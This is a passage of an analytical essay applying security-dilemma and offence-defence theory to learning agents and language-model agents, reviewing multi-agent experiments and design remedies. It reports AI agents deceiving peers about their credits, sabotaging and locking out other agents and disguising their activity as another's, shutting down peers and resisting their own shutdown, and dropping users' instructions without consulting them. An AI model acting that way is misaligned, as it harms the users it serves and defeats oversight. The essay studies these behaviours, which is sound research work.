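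The test measures predation more than preemption, because the victim's energy would be worth taking even if the victim were harmless. One attacker wrote that its neighbour had not answered a message and that taking its energy "may be the only way to survive". Another mentioned both its low energy and an earlier attack by its neighbour, so retaliation may have played a part. Fear may also have contributed, since either agent could kill the other. If a dead agent's energy disappeared, safety would be the main reason left to attack.

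### Five towns with the same laws

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more to do than a two-agent test with no food allows. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents, more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools. Agents could publish articles, do research and pass laws by a 70% vote. They kept lasting memories, including a record of their relationships with each other. They needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out.

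The tools let agents punch, threaten and rob one another and set fire to buildings, but the rules prohibited violence, theft and arson. All five towns had the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The table shows how many agents survived in each single-model town, and what share of each model's actions were offences there and in the mixed town.

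| Model | Survivors out of 10 | Offences in its own town | Offences in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% |

The number of agents that survived is a poor measure of how violent a town was, because agents died only if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. All the Gemini agents survived despite constant crime, while all the GPT-5-mini agents died even though there was hardly any crime. The Grok agents all died within the first week, but fighting may not have been the main cause.

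The Claude town had no violence but the most confirmed deception. Its agents falsely claimed 18 times to be out of credits while asking others for more.

Some of the violence may have come from the prompt. Agents had a need called Influence, which they could restore by writing good articles or getting proposals passed, but also by punching and intimidating others. The same passage described physical violence as criminal. The conflict mediator role came with instructions to create conflict, including through physical confrontations. Since every town used the same prompts, the differences between towns still suggest that the models responded differently to these mixed messages. Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and report that the general pattern held, but the figures come from one run per town.

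### Retaliation and an agent that changed its behaviour

Fighting in the Grok town began within hours. An agent called Blackbox punched the conflict mediator, Anchor, who punched back within the same minute. Just over an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. Five agents had committed offences by the end of the first day, and similar chains of retaliation continued for the rest of the run.

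These agents had little reason to strike preemptively because a punch in Emergence World, unlike a successful tag in Gathering, does not stop the victim from hitting back.

The mixed town had 237 offences, and two of its three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of them. The third, Anchor, whose role was conflict mediator, committed three. Agents running the same model can evidently behave very differently within one town.

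Kade, one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town, is the clearest case of an agent that behaved differently around different agents. It had committed no offences in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora repeatedly set fire to buildings, including Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then twice tried to steal its credits. These were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions.

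Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's behaviour shifts towards the norms of the agents around it. Retaliation explains the episode at least as well. Kade acted only against the agent that had burned its home, and the other Claude agent in the town committed no offences. Kade may have been just as ready to retaliate in the Claude town, where nobody gave it a reason to. A fairer test of drift would put a Claude agent among neighbours that attack one another but leave it alone, so that retaliation could not explain any attacks it made.

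The drop in Grok's offence rate from 4.6% to 0.4% has a similar problem. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained the Grok agents. But Grok filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, and Anchor's and Flora's were not among them. Those two roles accounted for much of the first day's fighting in the Grok town. Comparing the same three roles in both towns would show how much of the drop came from the neighbours.

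### When agents cannot tell friend from foe

Kade knew who had burned its home, but in one experiment in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), agents cannot see which faction another agent belongs to. This resembles Jervis's problem of telling hostile postures from peaceful ones. Six agents, three in a Blue faction and three in a Red one, share an 8-by-8 grid for 40 turns. Each faction gathers materials for its own building projects. Agents can also attack, with a 25% chance of success, or steal, with a 40% chance.

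The agents follow a list of written rules for their faction. Over 30 generations, a language model proposes changes to the rules, and a search process favours versions that score well. A faction's score is

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C,

where P is progress on its projects, V is the share of its members that survive, and C is the rate at which its members attack one another.

Kumar and colleagues first gave Blue fixed cooperative rules under which it never attacked. Red started with hostile rules and evolved to raise its own score. It improved by building more, and its results were almost uncorrelated with Blue's (0.088). Red's score included no reward for harming Blue, so the search did not directly select for hostility.

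The researchers then made the target Red's score minus Blue's, so any loss for Blue counted as a gain for Red. This created pressure to attack, but Red still trailed Blue in all 30 generations, by an average of 0.27. When both factions evolved under this kind of target, their scores were almost equal on average.

Rewarding harm to a rival increases greed, so the experiment is better evidence about predation than about fear. It also cannot show whether uncertainty about who is hostile leads to preemptive attacks, because Kumar and colleagues hid the factions in every version they report and published scores rather than attack rates. Showing the agents one another's factions in half the runs and counting first attacks would test this directly.

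Two variations changed how well the aggressor did. In one, both factions evolved, and Red could see a record of what all six agents did while Blue saw only its own members' actions. Red finished 0.415 ahead, compared with 0.267 when both sides saw everything. In the other, Blue again kept its fixed rules, and an attack's chance of success fell to 5% for a lone attacker but rose to 60% if an ally stood next to the target. Red's average deficit grew from 0.27 to 0.66. A coordinated attack was more likely to succeed than any attack under the original rules, but Red's agents could not see who their allies were, and they struggled to bring two allies to the same target.

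Each of these results comes from a single run, and each score averages only two episodes. The agents were also far less effective attackers than a hand-written 20-line program, which chased the nearest agent that was not an ally and killed every Blue agent by turn 8. The program presumably had access to the faction labels, which would have given it a large advantage over the language-model agents.

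### Three agents on one computer

Agents may also come into conflict when they don't know other agents are there. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite one piece of software in a different programming language. They worked from separate machines, but the software was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. Similar behaviour in real use had prompted the experiment.

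When something kept undoing their work, agents running on every model tested soon assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own versions and sabotaged the others', growing more aggressive as the conflict went on. They stopped one another's work, locked one another out of the machine and disguised their own activity, sometimes as another agent's.

Some agents recognised that they were doing harm. A Claude Mythos Preview agent considered locking out the other two and described this as "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed this against an endless conflict that would leave the software unusable.

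Anthropic sorted the conflicts by how they ended: one agent locked out the rest by force, all but one agent gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict was still unsettled after four hours. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce.

Episodes that end in a truce can still involve force. In some runs, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents won by force and later reversed what they had done. Anthropic notes that these models often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict, and that greater skill can let an agent take forceful action sooner.

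Truces became possible when agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions. They left written apologies, removed the harmful programs they had installed and asked for a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they agreed to test which programming language performed best and keep the winner. The agent using Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losing agents accepted the result, which ended the conflict but meant abandoning their users' instructions without consulting those users.

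### How closely does this fit a security dilemma?

The conflict has several features of a security dilemma. When an agent defends its work by restoring its own version of the software, it destroys another agent's work. The other agent cannot easily tell whether this is defence or sabotage, and it begins to protect its own version more forcefully. None of the agents had set out to obstruct the others, but by acting on a mistaken suspicion of sabotage, they began to sabotage each other.

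Using copies of one model may have made this worse. Anthropic reports that identical agents tend to make the same choices. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where they could talk, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. If one copy suspects sabotage and prepares to respond, the others probably do too.

The main difference is that the three tasks were incompatible. Only one language could win, so at least two tasks would have gone unfinished even if the agents had trusted each other completely. An agent that cared only about its assignment had a reason to lock out the others whether or not it feared them.

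An invented example with two agents shows how much the choice to fight depends on what else an agent cares about. Suppose completing its task is worth 10 to an agent and being locked out is worth 0. Fighting is worth 3, because an even chance of winning is worth 5 and damage from the conflict subtracts 2. A truce is worth 6, because a person may still choose the agent's version and the software keeps working in the meantime.

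| What the agent values | R | T | P | S | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its task and working software | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| These, and not harming a peaceful colleague | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −4 | 3 |

The first agent faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it should attack whatever the other does. The second loses 8 if it attacks a colleague that has done nothing hostile, which turns the game into a Stag Hunt. It should attack only if it thinks the other is more than 57% likely to attack. For this agent, learning that the interference came from conflicting instructions could be enough to end the fight. The truces fit the second case better, although the agents may have stopped for other reasons, such as concluding that neither side could win.

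Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, interprets the experiment as a sign of overeagerness, in which agents take extreme measures to complete a task. On this view, the agents' main error is putting their instructions ahead of the harm they do, and their suspicion of others matters less. Anderson also warns that the remedies may conflict, because agents need to resist exploitation without escalating every dispute, and to cooperate without secretly colluding. In a simulated business competition, Claude models lied to and threatened rivals after training that included resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both that training and some business-specific training, so the defensive training may have contributed to it.

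An unplanned incident comes closer to a security dilemma, because each agent could have completed its task without stopping the others. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, as quoted on Hacker News, agents working on mathematics problems sometimes started in the same directory by accident and had to share files and a limit on how often they could call the model. Many shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves.

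Even so, the agents' motive is uncertain. Shutting down another agent removes a threat, but it also frees shared resources, as tagging a rival does in Gathering. Some agents also mistakenly believed that a safety filter was stopping them, so they were not always responding to one another. Anthropic observed this only once. Repeating it with separate files and usage limits for each agent, while still letting them shut one another down, would show whether they attack when they have only safety to gain.

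## How well do the two theories predict when aggression arises?

Security dilemma theory predicts that even agents that prefer peace will attack if they are afraid enough of being attacked. Offence-defence theory predicts more attacks when attacking is easy compared with defending. To test the second prediction, researchers need to measure how easy attacking is without counting attacks.

### Measuring the balance in steps

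In 1998, the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed measuring the offence-defence balance by dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $2 million to overcome a $1 million defence, the ratio is 2. A higher ratio favours defence. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) takes this measure as a starting point.

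Agents in a gridworld spend steps instead of money, so a comparable measure is the exchange rate, the number of steps a victim loses for each step the attacker spends. On this measure, a higher number means a greater advantage for offence. If a hit removes a rival for 25 steps, lining up a shot takes 5 steps, and half of the shots hit, an attacker spends 10 steps per hit on average and the exchange rate is 25/10 = 2.5. Defence lowers the exchange rate by lowering the hit rate. If rivals learn to dodge and only one shot in five hits, an attacker spends 25 steps per hit and the exchange rate falls to 1.

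A high exchange rate doesn't guarantee that attacking is worthwhile, because the attacker doesn't receive the steps its victim loses. It gains only the extra apples it can pick while the rival is away. If g is that extra harvest per step, as a fraction of what the agent normally picks, attacking a peaceful rival pays when

g × exchange rate > 1.

In the earlier invented example of Gathering, when apples are scarce, an agent picks 0.05 apples per step beside a rival and 0.08 alone, so g is 0.6 and attacking is worthwhile once the exchange rate exceeds about 1.7. When apples are plentiful, g is zero and attacking a peaceful rival isn't worthwhile at any exchange rate.

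Fear can still lead to attacks when g is zero. With an exchange rate of 2.5, attacking a peaceful rival wastes 10 steps. Holding back against a hostile rival costs 25 steps. Attacking a hostile rival costs 10 or 25, depending on who hits first, for an average of 17.5 if both are equally fast. Attacking therefore saves 7.5 steps if the rival is hostile and wastes 10 if it isn't, so the attack threshold p* is 10/17.5, or 0.57. For any exchange rate e above 1, the same reasoning gives

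p* = 2 / (1 + e).

The threshold is 0.33 at an exchange rate of 5 and 0.18 at 10. At an exchange rate of 1 or below, attacking gains an agent nothing, even if it is certain that its rival will attack. This formula links the two theories. The offence-defence balance sets how much suspicion an agent needs before it attacks, and the security dilemma concerns where that suspicion comes from.

The offence-defence balance is often confused with one side's chance of winning. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) illustrates the difference with tanks in the 1930s. If Germany attacked successfully because it alone had worked out how to use tanks, then the balance of power had changed. Tanks favour offence only if they make attacking more valuable relative to defending, and they might have helped Germany just as much in defence. Similarly, in the commons experiment where only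 one of twelve agents had a working beam, that agent's success in holding territory shows the benefit of being the only one armed, but not whether beams favour attack.

### Predictions and results

The table compares what each theory predicts with what experiments on trained agents and language models found.

| Change | Security dilemma | Offence-defence balance | Result | Clean test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
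| Scarcer apples | Less fear, since a victim misses fewer apples | No change | More firing in Gathering | No. Greed rises as fear falls |
| Longer removal | More attacks | More attacks | More firing in Gathering | No. Greed rises too |
| Territory easier to hold | Fewer attacks | Fewer attacks | More inequality in the commons; no attack rates | No test |
| More agents | More attacks, unless others punish attackers | No change for any pair | 62% of language-model agents attacked in threes, 49% in pairs | Partly. One model accounts for much of the rise |
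| Known end | More attacks, if agents expect a late betrayal | No change | War in 100% of Chupilkin's games, up from 65% | No. The rules did not say how payoffs add up |
| Messages | Fewer attacks, if agents believe them | No change | War in 42.5% of games, down from 65% | No. The drop came before any message could arrive |
| Hostile agents easier to recognise | Fewer attacks on peaceful agents | No change in the balance itself | Kumar and colleagues hid the factions in every version | No test |

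The security dilemma correctly predicts whether removal time, the number of agents, a known end and messages raise or lower aggression. But greed was present in all four cases, and an agent that ignored danger would also fire more when a hit removed its rival for longer.

Scarcity is the best-documented cause of attacks among trained agents, and neither theory accounts for it. A beam is no more effective when apples are scarce, so the balance stays the same. Jervis argued that a hunter close to starvation has more to fear from being let down, but agents in Gathering cannot starve. Scarcity leads them to attack because it raises g, the benefit of having the rival out of the way. Both theories allow for aggressors that attack for gain, so this doesn't refute either one. But a researcher who knew only how dangerous the agents were to each other would miss the main reason they fight.

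The greater inequality on the walled maps in the commons is weak evidence about defensive advantage, because it could arise with very different amounts of fighting. The owner of a walled region might spend the whole episode shooting at intruders, or the others might have learned to stay away, so the owner rarely had to fire. In either case, one agent would get most of the apples.

### Agents that have yet to learn how to fight

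Unlike the armies of states that go to war, learning agents start without knowing how to use their weapons, and the theories explain little about how they acquire this skill. In Gathering, agents with larger networks fired more often and agents with a larger store of experience fired less often, although the map and the beam were the same.

The exchange rate can account for part of this effect because it depends on the agents as well as the rules. If a novice hits with one shot in fifty, it needs 250 steps per hit, so removing a rival for 25 steps gives an exchange rate of 0.1. When half its shots hit, the rate rises to 2.5. The same game therefore favours defence among beginners and offence among experts. The rate also rises when a large network improves aim and falls when a large store of experience improves dodging.

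Political scientists disagree about a similar choice. According to Fearon, Kaufmann and Glaser would calculate the balance by assuming that each side makes the best use of its technology. Fearon thinks the right method depends on the purpose, and that to predict behaviour we have to look at how states actually deploy their weapons. The second approach seems better for learning agents, because an exchange rate that assumes perfect aim is of little use in predicting what an agent that cannot yet aim will do.

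The exchange rate also doesn't account for the agent's discount factor. An attacker uses its steps first and benefits later, so an agent with a low discount factor, which gives less weight to later rewards, needs a higher exchange rate before attacking is worthwhile.

Aggression also depends on influences that have no obvious place in either theory. Two training runs with identical rules can differ by chance, with one settling into peace and the other into war. In Yasir and colleagues' Stag Hunts, agents often failed to learn to hunt together when the stag moved at random, although the rewards were the same. In Touchent's nuclear game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English, although the rival was equally harmless.

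### The record of human wars

Neither theory has a strong record of predicting wars between states. In 1995, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three preemptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War of 1967. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a best estimate of 29% of 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon, but this figure includes preventive wars. The share rose from 15–18% in 1815–1900 to 30–39% after 1945.

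The two counts are compatible if most of the wars in the larger group were preventive. They suggest that fear of future weakness has started more wars than fear of an imminent attack. The rarity of preemptive war is evidence against the idea that two frightened states will usually go to war. The security dilemma could still be common, since it can also produce arms races and crises that end without fighting.

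Offence-defence theory has had more trouble with its definitions. Jack Levy argued in 1984 that scholars used the term "offence-defence balance" too vaguely and broadly for it to be useful in theory. Fearon gives three reasons why the balance is hard to calculate from the weapons of a period. A single weapon may help both attack and defence. Inventions that appear around the same time may have opposite effects, as better army transport and breech-loading rifles did in the nineteenth century. And the same invention can favour offence for one state and defence for another.

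Fearon instead judged the balance from how wars unfolded. He took long wars of attrition with few decisive battles as a sign that defence had the advantage, and short, decisive wars as a sign that offence did. By this standard, defence was stronger in Europe from 1648 to 1789 than from 1815 to 1913. Armies in the earlier period spent much of their time besieging fortresses. The theory therefore predicts more wars in the later period, but Fearon found more in the earlier one, using data that Levy had compiled.

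| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power, per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Wars between great powers, per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| Average battle deaths in wars involving a great power | 152,000 | 38,620 |

The comparison has two weaknesses. Only four wars in the later period had great powers on both sides. Fearon notes that such wars had been growing less frequent since 1495, and whatever caused that trend could explain the quiet nineteenth century too. Fearon also gives two pieces of evidence for the theory. The great powers had not fought one another in the half-century since nuclear weapons made conquering a nuclear state so dangerous. Of the 67 interstate wars since 1815, 59 were between states that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. This fits the theory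 because distance makes attacking harder, although neighbours also have more to argue about.

Fearon explains the reversal by arguing that strong offence makes war a bigger gamble, which makes peaceful bargains easier to find. Suppose a state values a share x of a region's territory at √x, so that losing territory hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. If total victory and total defeat are equally likely and are the only outcomes, war is worth 0.5 to the state, the same as holding a quarter of the territory in peace. If victory, defeat and a stalemate that splits the territory equally are all equally likely, war is worth 0.57, the same as holding about 32%. Two such states would both prefer peace under any division between 25:75 and 75:25 when war is all or nothing, but only between 32:68 and 68:32 when stalemate is possible.

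This protection would not apply to ordinary learning agents. An agent that maximises average reward values both kinds of war at 0.5, so the extra risk doesn't deter it. Evidence that offence kept nineteenth-century Europe peaceful is therefore a poor reason to expect peace among such agents.

Fearon adds that states may respond to a dangerous technology by forming alliances against anyone who uses it. Technology that favours attackers could then coincide with peace, because governments feared war enough to prevent it. Agents in Gathering have no allies, so they cannot respond this way.

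Defenders of the theory give more weight to case studies. Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* describes ten ways easy conquest leads to war, and concludes from three cases (Europe and the United States since 1789, and ancient China) that the theory explains a great deal. Fearon objected that Van Evera's earlier work on the subject counted diplomacy as part of the balance, including whether states joined forces against aggressors. Saying that such diplomacy causes peace is close to saying that states are less likely to fight when they act to avoid war.

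Statistical tests have been less favourable. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, modelled how the numbers of wars and lesser militarised disputes in the international system varied over time. Their results cast doubt on the claim that shifts in the balance have an important effect on either. A defender of the theory could answer that the balance differs between pairs of states, and that a system-wide average hides these differences. Kaufmann and Glaser define the balance for particular pairs, by the ratio of forces a successful attack would need. But Fearon points out that giving up the system-wide balance also means giving up the claim that the balance explains how much war there is in the system.

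Even in theory, a shift towards offence may not steadily harm states. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) extends a later model of Fearon's and finds that states' welfare first falls and then rises as offence gains the advantage. Welfare includes the cost of arms as well as the damage from war, so this result does not predict how often states attack.

### When both sides invest more

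Using a single ratio also assumes that the balance stays the same as both sides grow stronger, but Garfinkel and Dafoe show why it may not. If a defender can afford to wall off only half its border, an attacker can go around the wall. Doubling the budget would pay for the rest of the wall and close the gap, so the second half is worth far more than the first.

They work this out in two models. In the first, an attacker can strike at any of several points on a front. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates at a few points. An attacker needs a larger force than the defender at a given point to break through, and only so many troops can fit there. In the second model, both sides search software at random for a fixed number of flaws. The attacker can exploit any flaw it finds that the defender has missed. With N flaws, and efforts of A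 and D that would each find one flaw per unit, the expected number the attacker can exploit is

A × (N − D) / N,

as long as neither effort exceeds N.

The table shows both models applied to cases where the two sides invest equally. The front has ten points and the software has ten flaws. Each point on the front holds at most 1 unit of force, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's force to break through.

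| Investment by each side | Force that breaks through | Flaws the attacker can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, as the two sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first because it can exploit gaps in the defence. Eventually the defender covers every gap and the attacker gets nothing. The turning point comes at a different level of investment in each model, so knowing that both sides are investing more is not enough to predict which will benefit. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that if automated tools tend to find the same flaws for both sides, defence does better than the simple model suggests.

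Four conditions are together enough to produce this pattern. First, a fully defended point can stop an attack. Second, with enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point. Third, at some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap. Fourth, the attack as a whole succeeds if it gets through at any point and fails otherwise. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defence against drone swarms may meet these conditions but missile defence probably doesn't.

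Gathering doesn't seem to meet them either. An agent cannot block a beam, and a well-aimed shot hits however carefully the agent watches its rival. More skill on both sides could therefore keep favouring attack. A room with a narrow entrance is different, since one guard may be able to cover every way in. In Melting Pot, selfish agents harvested far more in rooms that one agent could guard than in rooms that needed two guards. This fits the idea that a lone guard could close every gap only in the first kind of room. The scores don't measure how often the agents attacked, though, and guarding a room with a partner also requires trust.

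### Making the prediction first

If researchers call a game offence-dominant because its agents attacked, they cannot then use the offence-defence balance to explain the attacks. Fearon's historical method avoids this by using the course of wars to judge the balance and the number of wars to test the theory. Levy, whom Fearon quotes on this point, likewise held that researchers can use evidence that attackers usually win to predict how often states will go to war, but not to predict that attackers will win.

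The exchange rate also needs careful measurement, because agents that choose when to fire tend to fire when the shot is easy, so their hit rate makes attacking look easier than it is. A researcher could instead train some agents with a reward for each hit, let them attack ordinary agents in many positions, and calculate the exchange rate from those trials. The researcher would then test the prediction on new agents rewarded only for apples. Because rivals learn to dodge, the researcher would have to repeat the measurement at several stages of training.

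No published experiment with learning agents appears to have varied the balance in this way while keeping the gain from attacking fixed. The Gathering experiments came close by varying the removal time, but longer removals also left the attacker more apples. Kumar and colleagues changed an attack's chance of success, but they reported the factions' scores rather than how often agents attacked. The change also rewarded teamwork as well as aggression.

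A researcher could hold greed fixed while varying the removal time by giving each agent private apples, as in the four-cell test. Each hit takes 10 steps, so removing a rival for 25 or 50 steps gives an exchange rate of 2.5 or 5. If offence-defence theory is right about learning agents, attacks should become common once more than 57% of armed rivals are hostile at the lower rate, and more than 33% at the higher rate. If attacks begin at the same share of hostile rivals at both rates, the offence-defence balance isn't driving them. If agents attack unarmed rivals as often as armed ones, fear isn't driving the attacks either.

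## What designs keep learning agents from attacking?

An agent that prefers peace to a one-sided attack strikes only if it thinks the chance of being attacked, p, is above its threshold, p*. Designers can raise p* by reducing greed (T − R) or fear (P − S), or they can lower p. They usually need to reduce greed first, because while T exceeds R, an agent will attack even if it is sure it won't be attacked.

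| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate or plentiful resources | T falls relative to R | When resources are plentiful, a hit costs the victim more |
| Shorter removal, or a hit that takes longer to land | Greed and fear both fall | A hostile agent can still do damage |
| A binding fine paid to the victim | T falls and S rises | Something has to enforce the fine |
| Agents that value their rivals' rewards | T falls and S rises, but only in the agent's own valuation | Selfish rivals can exploit them |
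| Trust, reputation and messages | p falls | The information may be late, wrong or false |
| A sovereign whose decisions bind everyone | p falls | The sovereign can abuse its power |
| One agent that serves everyone | No rivals remain | One agent decides whose interests come first |

### Leaving less to gain

Designers can remove greed as a motive for attacking by supplying enough for everyone, as in the most plentiful versions of Gathering, but the victim then loses more from each hit. Giving each agent its own supply removes the gain from a rival's absence without increasing the victim's loss.

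More space can help too. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) trained agents in Harvest, a version of the commons game. When only two agents shared the map, selfish learners collected more in total than agents trained with any of the other methods. The map was wide enough for the two to stay out of each other's way, so they had little conflict to resolve.

Sometimes agents have enough for everyone but don't know how to divide it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine language-model agents had to share capacity without exchanging messages. Giving each agent a different number helped some groups spread out. Groups running the model Sol completed an average of 7.25 of eight jobs, compared with 6.00 without numbers and 5.12 when all nine agents had the same number. Gemini groups improved from 5.04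 to 7.25, while Haiku agents made the same choice in every condition. None of these agents could attack, but numbering agents is an easy way to divide a resource before they have a reason to fight over it.

### Making a first blow less harmful

Besides shortening the time that a hit removes an agent from the game, designers can make hits harder to land, for example with a shield that absorbs the first shot or a visible delay before the beam fires. The attacker then spends more steps on each hit, and its target has more time to respond. A shield also poses no threat to others, and in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, most people who acted on a threat preferred protection to attack.

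The ability to strike back can deter an attack by lowering T, but a learning agent has to connect the retaliation with its own earlier shot, which is difficult if the victim is removed for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 30 steps after an attack counts for 74% of its full value, and a loss after 90 steps counts for about 40%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss counts for 4% after 30 steps and almost nothing after 90. A shorter removal therefore makes retaliation a stronger deterrent, and it also makes the first hit less harmful.

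The victim also has to know whom to retaliate against. Designers who rely on retaliation therefore need to mark the attacker or give agents a memory, which the original Gathering agents lacked.

### Contracts that agents cannot break

A fine can reduce both greed and fear. If an attacker must pay its victim an amount F, T falls by F and S rises by F. If both attack, the payments cancel and P stays the same. In the starting case (R = 10, T = 7, P = 4 and S = 0), a fine of 2 raises p* from 0.43 to 0.71. A fine of 4 raises it to 1, because being attacked is then no worse than fighting.

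Christoffersen and colleagues let agents set such payments themselves. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents when they take certain actions. If all the others accept, the contract applies automatically for the rest of the episode. Any agent may still defect, but it cannot avoid the payment. If any agent refuses, they all play the original game.

Their first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = −1, T = 0, S = −3 and P = −2. Greed and fear are both 1, so both agents defect and get −2. If a contract makes a defector pay the other agent 1.5, T and S both become −1.5. Greed and fear both fall to −0.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. Each agent accepts because it expects −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

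Voluntary gifts do not have this effect. Agents that could give away some of their reward, but could not commit to doing so, did far worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma than agents with contracts. Once an agent has benefited from its partner's restraint, it has no reason to give its partner any reward in return.

Christoffersen and colleagues also proved that contracts can solve any such dilemma if the agents can see the full state of the game, the range of possible contracts is wide enough, and only one agent may propose contracts. Every equilibrium that doesn't depend on empty threats then gives the group the highest possible total reward.

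A contract may divide the total payoff very unequally, because the proposer can charge the others for signing. Suppose two agents would fight without a contract and get 4 each, but would get 10 each with one, before any fee. If the proposer charges a signing fee of 6, it ends up with 16 and the other agent with 4. The worse the other agent would do in a fight, the more the proposer can charge, so the threat of violence still affects who gets what. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't reliably fix this, since the best outcome for the group is then no longer guaranteed.

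In larger games, agents had trouble learning what each contract was worth. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had them first practise under randomly chosen contracts and later learn which to propose and accept. In nearly every version of Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic game, with groups of up to eight agents, this method matched or beat a single controller trained to run all the agents.

In the commons experiment by Perolat and colleagues, agents without beams often exhausted the apples. Christoffersen and colleagues also left the beam out of Harvest, but their contracts fined an agent up to 10 points for picking an apple with fewer than four others nearby. The fine discouraged overharvesting without agents having to disable each other. Because the agents had no weapons, the experiment does not show whether they would agree to a contract against attacks.

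### Agents that care about their rivals

Designers can also change what each agent values. Peysakhovich and Lerer call an agent prosocial if its reward includes some of its partner's:

(1 − w) × own reward + w × partner's reward.

A weight w of 0 makes the agent selfish, and 0.5 makes it value both rewards equally. The weight has the same effect on the agent's incentives as a fine of w(T − S). In the starting case, a weight of 0.25 raises p* from 0.43 to 0.68, and 0.5 raises it to 0.93. With a weight above about 0.57, the agent holds back even if it is certain to be attacked.

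Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either agent more prosocial enlarges the range of starting points from which two agents learn to cooperate in a Stag Hunt. In their simulations of this simple game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. A designer who controls only one agent might therefore improve the outcome for both, and the prosocial agent can earn more reward than a selfish one would have.

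The benefit was less reliable in larger groups. Five agents played a Stag Hunt on a network, each using one action against all its neighbours. Making one agent prosocial helped considerably if that agent was the hub connecting all the others, but little if every agent was connected to every other. In another game, the lowest effort among five agents determined everyone's reward, and the group did badly even when all five were prosocial.

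The result also depended on how easily agents could discover cooperation. In a gridworld where waiting for plants to ripen brought both agents more reward, a single prosocial agent helped because its partner soon learned to wait too. In another gridworld, a stag chased the nearest agent and injured any agent that met it alone. A single prosocial agent made little difference because early random movement rarely brought both agents to the stag together. An agent too inexperienced to cooperate may learn to avoid cooperation before its prosocial reward has much effect.

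A prosocial reward does not protect an agent from a selfish rival. A fine compensates the victim of a one-sided attack, whereas a prosocial victim still loses the apples, even if the attack may lower its reward less. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that prosocial agents may be exploited outside Stag Hunts, and that selfish play is better against a partner that will not adapt. In Melting Pot, hostile visitors exploited groups trained on shared reward.

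Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents simple versions of guilt and envy. Guilt reduces an agent's reward when it is ahead of others, and envy reduces it when the agent is behind. Each agent could see a running measure of every agent's recent rewards.

In a two-agent attack game, guilt lowers T and envy lowers S. If the penalty is a quarter of the difference between the agents' rewards, guilt raises p* from 0.43 to 0.54 in the starting case, but envy lowers it to 0.34. Being attacked is worse for an envious agent because it loses reward from the attack and is also penalized for doing worse than its attacker.

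Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Agents could fine one another with a beam that, like the one in Gao and Ventresca's study, removes nobody from the game. In Cleanup, groups of guilty agents found a good solution in which two members regularly cleaned the river. Most of the group had to be guilty agents for this to work, because the others could exploit them. In Harvest, one envious agent was enough to make the harvest sustainable. It fined other agents as soon as they took too much.

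The fines used up a large part of what the group gained, and agents can also use the power to punish as a weapon. In a separate test, two agents collected apples in different rooms, one of which had twice as many apples. The agent with fewer apples could press a button to destroy those its neighbour had not yet collected. Selfish agents had no reason to press it, but envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples. Their target posed no danger and had broken no rule, so neither fear nor a wish to protect the commons explains these attacks.

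### Trust and reputation

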